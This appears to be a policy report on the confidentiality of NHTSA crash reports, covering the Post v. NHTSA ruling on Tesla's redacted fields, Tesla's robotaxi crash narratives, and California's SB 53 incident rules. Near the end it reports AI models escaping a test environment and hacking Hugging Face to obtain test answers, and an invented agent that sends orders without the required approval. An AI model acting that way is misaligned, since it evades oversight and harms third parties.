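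## The lawsuit over Tesla's crash reports

The FDA decides what to remove from a device report before publishing it, whereas the US regulator for road safety lets companies mark what they consider confidential in their crash reports. The regulator keeps the marked text secret until its chief lawyer has ruled on the claim. Companies can mark text in only three fields, which correspond closely to the model version, deployment context and failure narrative of an AI incident report. The Washington Post sued for the details that the regulator was withholding, and in March 2026 a federal court considered each field separately.

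### Who reports crashes, and when

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued its Standing General Order in 2021, requiring named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that can partly or wholly drive themselves. The current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, though often only on certain roads or in certain weather. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must pay attention throughout. The Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems in the cars Tesla sells to the public are Level 2.

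A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash meets one of these conditions:

| Deadline | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, or a vehicle towed away |
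| 15th of the following month | No report required | Any other crash with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears only an unverified allegation. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) counted 106 companies under the order and estimated about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. It put the work at two hours per crash report, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time.

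NHTSA publishes the reports monthly as files anyone can download. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the files show the company, the make and model, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and whether the police investigated. Each report has its own number, and a second number links reports about the same crash. To protect privacy, the agency leaves out the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number.

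### The three fields that a company can mark as confidential

The report form has a box marked "CBI", for confidential business information, next to three fields: the automation system's version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work.

The version and narrative fields in a crash report closely match those in an AI incident report. The design domain field is a looser match for deployment context because it covers only one part of it. Other parts, such as the road type and surface, stay public. In the invented electricity case, the equivalent of the design domain field would be a box recording whether the agent had stayed within its stated limit, which was that the clerk had to approve every order.

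NHTSA refuses confidentiality for every other field because the public can already get that kind of information from the police and from the agency's own crash databases. It tells companies in advance that it "will not keep this information confidential". The EMA has a similar rule against redacting what is already public, but NHTSA applied its reasoning once to the whole form instead of repeating it for each report, which is sensible with thousands of reports a year.

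The same reasoning could make part of the narrative public. Police officers also write accounts of how vehicles moved before a collision, so a sentence such as "the car turned left into the path of a motorcycle" is hardly a business secret, though a description of how the software interpreted the motorcycle might be. In principle, the form allows for this distinction. If a company ticks the box for the version or the design domain, the form replaces the whole answer with a redaction notice. In the narrative, however, the company must put brackets around the words it wants to hide, and NHTSA may publish anything outside them.

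The company must then send NHTSA's chief counsel a letter justifying the claim, a certificate, and copies of the report with and without redactions. NHTSA asks for claims "narrowly tailored" to the information the law protects. But it keeps the marked text secret while the chief counsel considers the letter, so a company that makes a broad claim can keep more text from the public during that time, even if the claim eventually fails. The EMA, by contrast, decides on the redactions before it publishes the document.

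Tesla has made broad confidentiality claims in other correspondence with the agency. In one letter, Tesla argued that its entire submission should be kept secret partly because it contained a full vehicle identification number, which might identify someone. Deleting the number would have solved that problem. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), which concerned material connected with a single crash report, asked the agency to withhold everything in the submission that the company had marked as confidential business information.

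### What US law lets an agency withhold

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. According to a Department of Justice guide, the federal appeals court in Washington limits trade secrets to information about the "productive process". The court reaffirmed this definition in 2001 in a consumer group's case against NHTSA. Crash narratives seldom contain information about how a product is made, so the dispute over Tesla's reports was about the broader category of confidential commercial information.

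In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court explained what "confidential" means. A South Dakota newspaper had asked for figures on how much each store received in food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped this requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

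NHTSA wrote its order with this test in mind. In the passage that makes most of the form public, NHTSA cites the case and tells companies that it doesn't promise to keep those fields confidential, so a company can't easily claim later that it relied on such a promise. NHTSA left open the possibility of confidentiality for the three marked fields.

Besides confidentiality, the agency must show that disclosure would cause some harm. In 2016 Congress amended the Act so that an agency may withhold a record under most exemptions only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of freedom-of-information rulings, reports that courts require agencies withholding company information to show "genuine harm" to the company's economic or business interests, which would dissuade others from giving the government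 similar information. The EU courts apply a similar test, which also requires a foreseeable harm to a specific interest.

### What Tesla and the Post argued

The Post sued in May 2024, according to docket entries listed by Law360 (2024). The newspaper argued that NHTSA published basic facts about crashes but withheld critical details about the technology in use and the circumstances and locations of the crashes. NHTSA replied that the information was exempt from disclosure. Tesla took part in the case on the agency's side, and in June 2025 it asked the judge to rule against the Post.

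Tesla's main argument was that rivals could use the data to judge each version of its system. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports that the company feared competitors might work out how many crashes involved each version. *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025) summarises Tesla's argument in the motion that competitors would normally have to spend heavily to learn what Tesla had learned from developing its systems.

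The company also feared "disparagement harm". Crash reports may reflect only preliminary investigations, and Tesla argued that rivals could draw "speculative conclusions" from them and promote their own technology over Tesla's.

These two arguments conflict. If the reports are too preliminary to show which version is better, a rival's engineers would learn little from them, and if they do show it, buyers and safety researchers have a strong interest in knowing it too. Bad data can still make an effective advertisement, as Tesla could argue, but that harm comes from people misreading the data, and Tesla could reduce it by publishing a correction.

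The Post replied that the software version was not secret, because drivers can see it on their cars' screens. Tesla answered that owners might know the version, the road conditions and their own behaviour before a crash, but share this information with the company expecting it to stay private. That concern is reasonable for where people drive and what they were doing at the wheel, but weaker for a version name, which is the same for everyone who has installed that software.

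### The ruling of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, the federal district court in Washington ruled for each side on some of the disputed information in *WP Company LLC v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*.

| Information | May NHTSA withhold it? | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's version data | Yes | Tesla treats it as confidential, and disclosure would cause competitive harm |
| Tesla's narratives | Yes | The same |
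| Whether Tesla's cars were within their design domain | Not on the evidence so far | The parties still dispute whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | Not on the evidence so far | NHTSA did not show how each company treats its own information |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided | The privacy interest looks very small, but the court needed to know more about it |

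*Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) specifies that the protected version data covers both hardware and software.

Tesla succeeded where other manufacturers did not mainly because it had supplied evidence. NHTSA had pointed to the manufacturers' requests for confidentiality and its own decisions to grant them. According to FOIA Advisor, the court found that these might indicate how a company treats its information but could not prove it "without more". The relevant practice is that of the particular company, not the industry. NHTSA's declaration had gaps in Tesla's case too, but Tesla's submission filled them for at least some of the data.

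This part of the ruling should encourage anyone who wants regulators to examine secrecy claims properly, because the court did not accept a ticked box and a letter of approval as enough. Under the same law, an AI developer that wanted to withhold a version number would have to show that it actually keeps it secret.

The court was more favorable to Tesla on assurances of confidentiality. It found that NHTSA had "routinely" granted the company's requests, with few exceptions, and that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this. An agency that approves confidentiality requests without much scrutiny can therefore strengthen the legal case for approving later ones. Other courts in Washington also consider the government's assurances relevant, so a new AI regulator should be careful about what it promises in its first year.

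The court rejected the Post's argument about the screens in drivers' cars. It held that the information Tesla submits to the government in aggregate does not lose its confidentiality because individual facts are accessible through a touch screen or phone app. That distinction is fair, since a driver can see the version in one car but cannot learn which version was running in a stranger's crash. But it means that Tesla is protecting the link between a version and a list of crashes, rather than the version's name, which thousands of people can read. That link is safety information as much as commercial information.

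The outcome was different for the design-domain field, perhaps because it contains so little information. Knowing that a car was outside its intended conditions would not show a rival how Tesla's software works. Disclosure could embarrass Tesla if many crashes happened inside the design domain, where the system should perform well, but embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy than the risk of helping a competitor.

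The requirement that disclosure would dissuade companies from reporting also seems ill-suited to the Standing General Order, because manufacturers must report or face daily penalties. If publicity led their lawyers to write shorter narratives, NHTSA could ask follow-up questions and penalise incomplete reports.

NHTSA withheld exact crash locations for a separate reason, personal privacy. The court thought that a spreadsheet of coordinates, addresses and postcodes would not identify anyone by itself, and described the privacy interest as "at most, barely greater than de minimis", or almost too small to matter. It also saw some public interest in the locations, but wanted more information before weighing that interest against privacy. Location is part of the deployment context and can matter a great deal for a car, since ten crashes at one junction may point to a confusing road layout, while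 one crash at each of ten similar junctions may point to the software.

### Why outsiders want a crash count for each version

Tesla does not want its rivals to count crashes by software version, but that count is one of the first an independent safety researcher would want. If an update makes a car worse at detecting stationary vehicles, crashes into stationary vehicles should cluster in cars that have installed it.

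A count by version can mislead, as Tesla argued, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. Suppose that cars with release A had 60 crashes and cars with release B had 30. Release A looks twice as bad. But if drivers covered 300 million miles with A and 50 million with B, the rates reverse the picture:

release A: 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 crashes per million miles

release B: 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 crashes per million miles

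Release B would have three times the crash rate. Even this comparison would be unfair if drivers used B mostly on city streets and A mostly on motorways. The best remedy would be to publish mileage and road type for each version. That would make the crash count more useful, but it would also give rivals a better measure of Tesla's progress, so the commercial objection would grow stronger as the safety data improved. No choice of fields removes this conflict, because a reliable crash rate is useful both to rivals and for judging safety.

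Comparisons between manufacturers can also mislead. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data after a crash may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Tesla could reasonably object if a newspaper ranked it against a company that learns of few of its own crashes. The objection is weaker when the comparison is between two versions of Tesla's own software, provided that the cars running them report crashes in the same way.

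One could answer that NHTSA sees every field and can make the comparison itself. The agency does use the reports. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, which was operating automated cars in Texas, after a review of crash footage and the reports Avride had filed, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. The agency publicly named the driving tasks involved, such as changing lanes and responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the road.

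NHTSA gave a similar account of Tesla in March 2026, when it stepped up an investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system had failed either to detect that its view was impaired or to warn the driver in time. The system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency listed six more incidents by their public report numbers, but readers who look these up can see only the parts that Tesla had not kept confidential.

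Such notices give the public some of what a redacted narrative conceals, but they cover only the crashes that NHTSA chooses to investigate, and readers have to trust its analysis. An earlier Tesla case gives a reason for caution. After a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, NHTSA investigated and reported in January 2017 that the rate of crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla added a steering feature called Autosteer. A version field makes the same sort of before-and-after comparison possible.

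According to *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe, 2019), NHTSA refused a sceptical researcher's request for the underlying data, and the researcher sued and won. The reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's*, found that the agency's conclusion was "not well-founded". The problem was in the mileage data, which are needed to calculate crash rates before and after the change. The error favoured the company, and the regulator had used it to reassure the public. Outsiders could not have found the error while the data stayed secret.

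The Autosteer case supports the Post's position, but it also shows the limits of the data the newspaper requested. The researcher needed mileage as well as crash data. With every version and narrative in the Standing General Order data, the Post could have spotted clusters and asked better questions, but without mileage it could not have calculated whether one version was safer than another.

NHTSA lost an earlier case on this subject in 2008, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not withhold key data on serious accidents that the agency had gathered under its "early warning" programme (Automotive Fleet, *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public*, 2008).

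### NHTSA keeps the order unchanged

While the Post's case was before the court, NHTSA needed approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. It asked for public comments in March 2026 and received fourteen. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, supported another three years of reporting but objected to the redactions. Its submission, *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, accepted that some technical specifications might deserve protection as trade secrets, but argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". It singled out the narrative as valuable to researchers.

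This position is close to the form's existing rule, under which companies are supposed to bracket only the sensitive words in a narrative. But Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to presume that the narrative is public, so a company would have to give an unusually good reason to hide any of it.

The organisation also pointed out that some crashes are never reported. A company has to report a crash only when it receives notice of it, so one that does not collect crash data from its cars may learn of a crash late or never. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks afterwards. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators contacted the company a month later. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed them to send crash data. Consumer Reports proposed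 that any company technically able to monitor its vehicles be required to find and report crashes.

In a notice published on 26 May 2026, NHTSA left the order unchanged. It replied that "notice" already includes information from any source and in any form. That does not answer the criticism, because a company can still avoid receiving the information. An AI law that required developers to report only the incidents they knew about would create the same incentive to monitor less.

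The transport departments of Virginia and Texas were among those that had raised concerns about the public data. The agency said federal law prevents it from releasing protected business information to anyone outside the agency, including state governments. A state that allows automated cars on its roads therefore gets the same redacted file as any other reader. The arrangement makes no exception for officials or researchers who might need the narrative and could agree to protect it.

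NHTSA also declined to collect mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for spotting defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. The decision fits the order's purpose and spares companies some work. But without mileage data, Tesla can argue, with some justification, that crash counts by version would mislead people.

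Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA answered that verification would delay the reports, and that it already checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints from owners. Those checks matter because companies do not always report on time. In September 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was auditing the company's compliance with the order. Staff had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes.

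The three fields may be debated again. NHTSA said it would continue to review the redacted information to see whether it could lawfully release more, and that it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. The order lasts three years from April 2025. According to Inside Global Tech, Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would direct the agency to write safety rules for automated vehicles.

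NHTSA could change the legal position with a new regulation, without an amendment to the Freedom of Information Act. The regulation could state that the agency offers no assurance of confidentiality for version names or crash narratives, as it already does for the rest of the form. It would then be harder for Tesla to claim that it relied on the agency's past practice, though it could still argue that it keeps the information private and that disclosure would harm the company. A company can also give up confidentiality voluntarily, and the narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes did eventually become public.

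## Tesla's robotaxi crashes before and after the narratives were released

Tesla began offering rides in self-driving taxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars that each carried an employee called a safety monitor. The cars use an automated driving system, so NHTSA's order requires Tesla to report even minor crashes. For most of the following year, Tesla marked its crash narratives as confidential, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, which also run automated cars, published detailed accounts. The electric-car news site Electrek reported in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* that all 17 of Tesla's narratives appeared in NHTSA's public files in May 2026.

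No court forced Tesla to release the narratives. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, has copied one of the refiled records in its *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In that record, Tesla mentions refiling it on 20 March 2026. Five days later, a federal court ruled in the Post's lawsuit that NHTSA could keep Tesla's narratives secret. By then journalists had drawn conclusions from the redacted versions, so the release shows which of those conclusions were right.

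### What the redacted records allowed

A redacted record still contained the coded fields, where a company enters a number or picks from fixed options. These fields gave the city, the month, the Tesla's speed and movement, what it collided with and how badly anyone was hurt. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

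Electrek turned that count into a crash rate, which Fortune (2026) repeated. The fleet had covered about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January:

800,000 miles ÷ 14 crashes ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

Fortune noted that the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to Tesla's own safety reports. The robotaxis therefore seemed to crash four times as often, which Electrek called "a fundamental performance gap".

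Chance does not explain a gap that large. With 14 crashes, the usual 95% margin of error runs from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, well short of 229,000. A difference in what counts as a crash could explain more of it. Tesla had to report a wheel touching a kerb, which a private driver would rarely report.

| Question | From the coded fields alone | With the narratives |
|---|---|---|
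| How many crashes? | 17 | 17 |
| How fast was the Tesla going? | 0 to 27 mph, 5.9 mph on average | The same |
| Was anyone hurt? | Two minor injuries, one with a hospital visit | The same, and how each happened |
| Who ran into whom? | Fairly clear for the six crashes at 0 mph | Clear for nearly all |
| Who was driving? | Apparently the automated system | A remote operator in two crashes |
| How often do the cars crash? | About once per 57,000 miles, on estimated mileage | No better answer |

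### What the 17 narratives added

The narratives are only a few sentences long, but they are enough to sort the crashes by type.

| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping | 7 | Four cars or trucks and a motor scooter hit it from behind; a pedicab clipped its mirror; a bus sideswiped it |
| The automated system hit a stationary object | 6 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a parked tow truck and two kerbs, one of them after a puncture |
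| A remote operator was driving | 2 | The car hit a metal fence and a construction barricade |
| Other | 2 | A dog ran into the road; a car reversed into the moving Tesla |

Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, sorted the crashes slightly differently, placing eight under third parties, seven under contact by the automated system and two under remote operators. The main difference is the crash involving the dog, which Alvarez classified as contact by the automated system although the car had slowed and steered away.

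Much of the detail in the released narratives helped Tesla. In the crash with the hospital visit, an SUV hit the Tesla from behind as the Tesla crept forward at a yield sign, and the safety monitor later reported pain. The coded fields showed a Tesla moving at 2 mph, an SUV and an injury, which could easily suggest that the Tesla had hit the SUV. The only other injury happened while a remote operator was driving, so the automated system didn't hurt anyone by driving into something in any of these 17 crashes.

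Electrek correctly concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, and said it had suspected this all along. Other road users caused eight of the 17, the dog caused one, and remote operators were driving in two more. But a passenger would reasonably hold Tesla responsible for its remote operators as well as its software, and therefore for eight of the crashes, or nearly half.

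Tesla's crashes also resemble those of other automated cars. NHTSA researchers used narratives and coded data to sort 1,437 crashes of light automated vehicles, and 31% were rear-end collisions. Five of Tesla's 17 crashes (29%) were also rear-end collisions, though a sample this small could match by chance. The researchers can do this work in public because most companies don't keep their narratives confidential. A presentation by NHTSA (2026) quotes one in which a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV, a cause that would not be clear from a code for "sideswipe".

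The six collisions with stationary objects count against Tesla. Several of the objects were thin, low or sticking out into the road, and in two cases the car was reversing. Electrek suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors might have helped, but the narratives are only a few sentences each, which is too little to establish whether they would have.

However, the narratives can help readers spot a recurring problem. In September 2025 a Tesla turned into a car park in Austin and hit a metal chain. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) pointed out that another did the same in Dallas in May 2026. Tesla coded the Austin chain as "Other Fixed Object", which it also used for a kerb and for the construction barricade, so a reader with only the codes could not have connected the two crashes.

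### The crashes under remote operators

The least flattering discovery was that remote operators had crashed Tesla's robotaxis. In July 2025, a car stopped at the side of a street and failed to continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

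The coded fields alone would have led readers to blame the software for leaving the road. In Platform Aeronaut's copy of the barricade record, Tesla listed the automated system as "Verified Engaged", the driver or operator as "None", and the car's movement as a lane or road departure. The narrative partly clears the software, which had stopped, but it also shows that Tesla's backup for a stuck car could cause a crash.

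Tesla began to code such crashes more accurately after the release. It first entered the operator as "Remote" for a crash in May 2026, when a remote operator trying to free a car from a dead-end street in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph. By November the company had reported 43 robotaxi crashes, five of them under remote operators, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). In two of those five reports, only the narrative shows that a person was driving.

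Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. In Waymo's case, the difference comes from the system's design. The company told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. It has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but said it had never used it outside training.

The crash reports do not show how dangerous Tesla's remote driving is, because interventions that go well do not produce crash reports and Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over. Electrek observed that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, but that would be true however safe the operators were.

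### Where the narratives and the coded fields disagree

The barricade record is not the only one with a contradiction, and most of the others concern less important details.

| Crash | Narrative | Coded field |
|---|---|---|
| Barricade, January 2026 | A remote operator was driving | Operator: "None" |
| Trailer hitch, October 2025 | The side mirror touched the hitch; no mention of a tow | The Tesla was towed |
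| Reversing car, September 2025 | In a car park; no mention of a tow | At an intersection; the Tesla was towed |
| SUV in a car park, June 2026 | The Tesla had come to a stop | The Tesla was "Backing" |

The two tow entries may be clerical errors, since a clipped mirror rarely requires a tow. When Tesla refiled the record about the metal chain, it wrongly reported that the airbags had gone off and that the car had been towed. It corrected both entries and explained the mistake in the narrative. The records of the trailer hitch in Platform Aeronaut's copy and of the reversing car in the same collection may contain the same mistake, uncorrected.

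Such errors matter because a tow makes a crash look more serious. Outsiders can find them only if they have both the codes and the narrative. Both come from Tesla, and outsiders can't always tell which is right. An AI regulator that publishes the two together would let readers catch mistakes its staff had missed, but it would still need logs to determine which account was correct.

The release also left one of the three disputed fields nearly empty. Platform Aeronaut's copies list the automation feature only as "ADS" (automated driving system), with no release number. If Tesla updated its software between the crashes involving chains in Austin and Dallas, readers cannot tell whether the update was meant to fix the problem.

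### Whether rivals gained anything

Tesla had argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public. Electrek and Alvarez each went through all 17 narratives, and neither identified anything a competitor could copy. Most of the narratives describe how the vehicles moved and who was on board. None of them describe what the cameras detected or how the software chose a path, which are the details a rival's engineers would want.

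This is weak evidence that the release did no harm, since a competitor that learned something useful would be unlikely to announce it. But Tesla has kept publishing robotaxi narratives, which supports the same conclusion. One of them, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, describes a car that hit a pothole in Dallas in September 2026. Waymo and Zoox had published their own narratives for years.

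The remote-operator crashes gave rivals material for their marketing, the "disparagement harm" Tesla had warned about in court. But secrecy may have damaged Tesla's reputation more. While the narratives were hidden, newspapers repeated a crash rate that did not account for the rear-end collisions. Torque News reported that insurance analysts thought the lack of detail forced insurers to assume the worst when setting prices.

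The release did not test Tesla's main argument, about rivals comparing its software versions, because Tesla has not published any useful version numbers.

### The driver-assistance reports that Tesla still redacts

Tesla has not extended this openness to the cars it sells. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla redacts 99.9% of the narratives in its driver-assistance reports, and that it almost always redacts the software version and the design-domain field too. Tesla files about 85% of all such reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Electrek acknowledges that this large share is not alarming in itself, because Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers.

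General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Electrek gives no equivalent figures for the other two fields. Tesla is also not the only company to have claimed confidentiality, since the court in the Post's case considered information from other manufacturers too. So the evidence that Tesla is unusual is strong for narratives but weaker for version numbers.

Redaction can leave very little in a report. One Platform Aeronaut record of a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 shows that a Model Y going straight at 69 mph on a highway in clear weather collided with a passenger car. Tesla redacted the narrative and gave the injury severity as unknown.

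### How Electrek identified the crashes anyway

The remaining fields are enough to identify many of the fatal crashes. NHTSA removes the day to protect privacy but leaves the time, which it records in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Electrek converts the recorded time to local time and compares it with the time police gave to the press. It then checks that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome match, and that no other crash that month fits.

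Electrek matched one of Tesla's reports to a fatal crash on a Florida motorway. Police had reported that a lorry struck a stationary Model 3 at about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025 (01:25 UTC on 7 October), killing the driver, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). In its report, Tesla recorded a speed of 0 mph and a driver-assistance system as verified engaged. Electrek also matched a report to a very similar crash that happened in Arizona later that month.

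Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes in this way by 15 October 2026, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more in November. The press had covered the first nine as ordinary accidents. When a car killed a motorcyclist in Ohio, news outlets did not identify the car as a Tesla. Prosecutors in Illinois are now reviewing a crash that killed a passenger.

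These matches are inferences, and Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla's secrecy. But later federal data supported one of them. Electrek had noticed that a fatal crash in New Jersey was missing from the data, and NHTSA's next release included it, with driver assistance verified as engaged.

A correct match does not show that the system caused the crash, because the driver may have taken over within the 30-second reporting window. Readers also cannot tell which product was running. Electrek suspects Full Self-Driving in the Illinois case because the car was turning left at an intersection, but the version field might have shown whether that is right.

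The redactions therefore did not hide where and when these people died, or that a driver-assistance system had been on, but they did hide what the car did and which software it was running. Florida troopers could not explain why the Model 3 had stopped in a live traffic lane, and the public still does not know whether Tesla can explain it.

Electrek also accuses Tesla of releasing crash details selectively. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, details came out that let the company point out that the driver had overridden the system. A company that can publish favourable accounts and withhold the rest gives the public a biased sample, much as drug companies did with their press releases about FDA rejections.

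An AI regulator could make the same mistake with the invented electricity case by removing the supplier's name but publishing the month, the region and the number of homes without power. If a local newspaper had covered the disconnections, a reader could identify the supplier within minutes but would not learn why the agent had sent the orders.

### Why crash rates still need mileage

Even complete narratives would not have corrected Electrek's estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, because the problem is the mileage, which covers "paid" miles. According to the narratives, at least eight of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If "paid" miles are those driven with a customer on board, the estimate counts these crashes but not the miles driven between rides, which makes the robotaxis look worse than they were.

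The narratives also tempt readers into an unfair correction. Other road users caused six of the 14 crashes, and removing them improves the rate:

800,000 miles ÷ 8 crashes = 100,000 miles per crash

But readers can compare this with Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles for the average driver only if that figure also leaves out crashes that someone else caused. Later estimates also depend on mileage. Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without safety monitors, or about one per 80,000 miles, but NHTSA does not require mileage reports that could confirm that mileage.

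Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the problem in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They were mainly concerned with Tesla's own claims, such as its finance chief's reported statement that a car using Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a person. The senators objected that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which includes many milder crashes. Tesla also counted a crash against the software only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds.

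Both flaws are serious, and both make Tesla look safer. The critics' estimates could be wrong in the other direction, and NHTSA has no mileage data to correct either side. Three weeks after the agency declined to collect mileage, the senators asked it to require companies to disclose miles travelled, the number of vehicles, the type of road and the method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of events short of a crash, such as cars that block emergency vehicles.

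The senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla "redact all details" of its crashes. That overstates the secrecy, since the coded fields were public and the robotaxi narratives had come out the month before. Their request for mileage is harder to dismiss, because Tesla already advertises crash rates per mile and would struggle to argue that its total mileage is a secret. It would have a better case for withholding the mileage of each software version.

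## What AI incident laws in the US states and the EU keep confidential

NHTSA publishes crash reports and lets companies ask it to withhold three fields. The first US state laws on AI incidents keep the whole report confidential and provide for a yearly summary instead. California passed its law first, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm and gives members of the public some scope to request a report, though the outcome of a request is hard to predict.

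### Which events California counts

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers may report incidents involving smaller models but do not have to. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

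California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. The first concerns a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds.

| What happened | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone stole, altered or gained access to the model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
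| A "catastrophic risk" came true | Harm on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event |
| The model went out of control | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not come from a test designed to provoke it |

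A risk is catastrophic only if the model also did one of three things: gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Most near misses therefore don't count, and only the rule on deception covers events that hurt nobody.

In the invented electricity case, a person went to hospital after the agent sent disconnection orders without a clerk's approval. If Calder 3 were a frontier model, the developer would have to decide whether this was a "loss of control", a phrase the Act does not define. A lawyer could argue either side, because the agent ignored a limit for two days but staff stopped it once they noticed. A developer that decided the event did not qualify would not file a report.

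An incident in July 2026 tested the definition. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

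At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, concluded more cautiously that three of the four categories did not apply and that the fourth, on deception, might. It also called the Act's definition of catastrophic harm "an exceptionally high bar" for a duty that is so easy to meet.

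The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Companies thus sometimes publish more than the law requires, but a Stanford University group that tracks transparency found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the Act. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The main proposals in that announcement would give the state more information but would not make the reports public.

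### What a California report contains and who may read it

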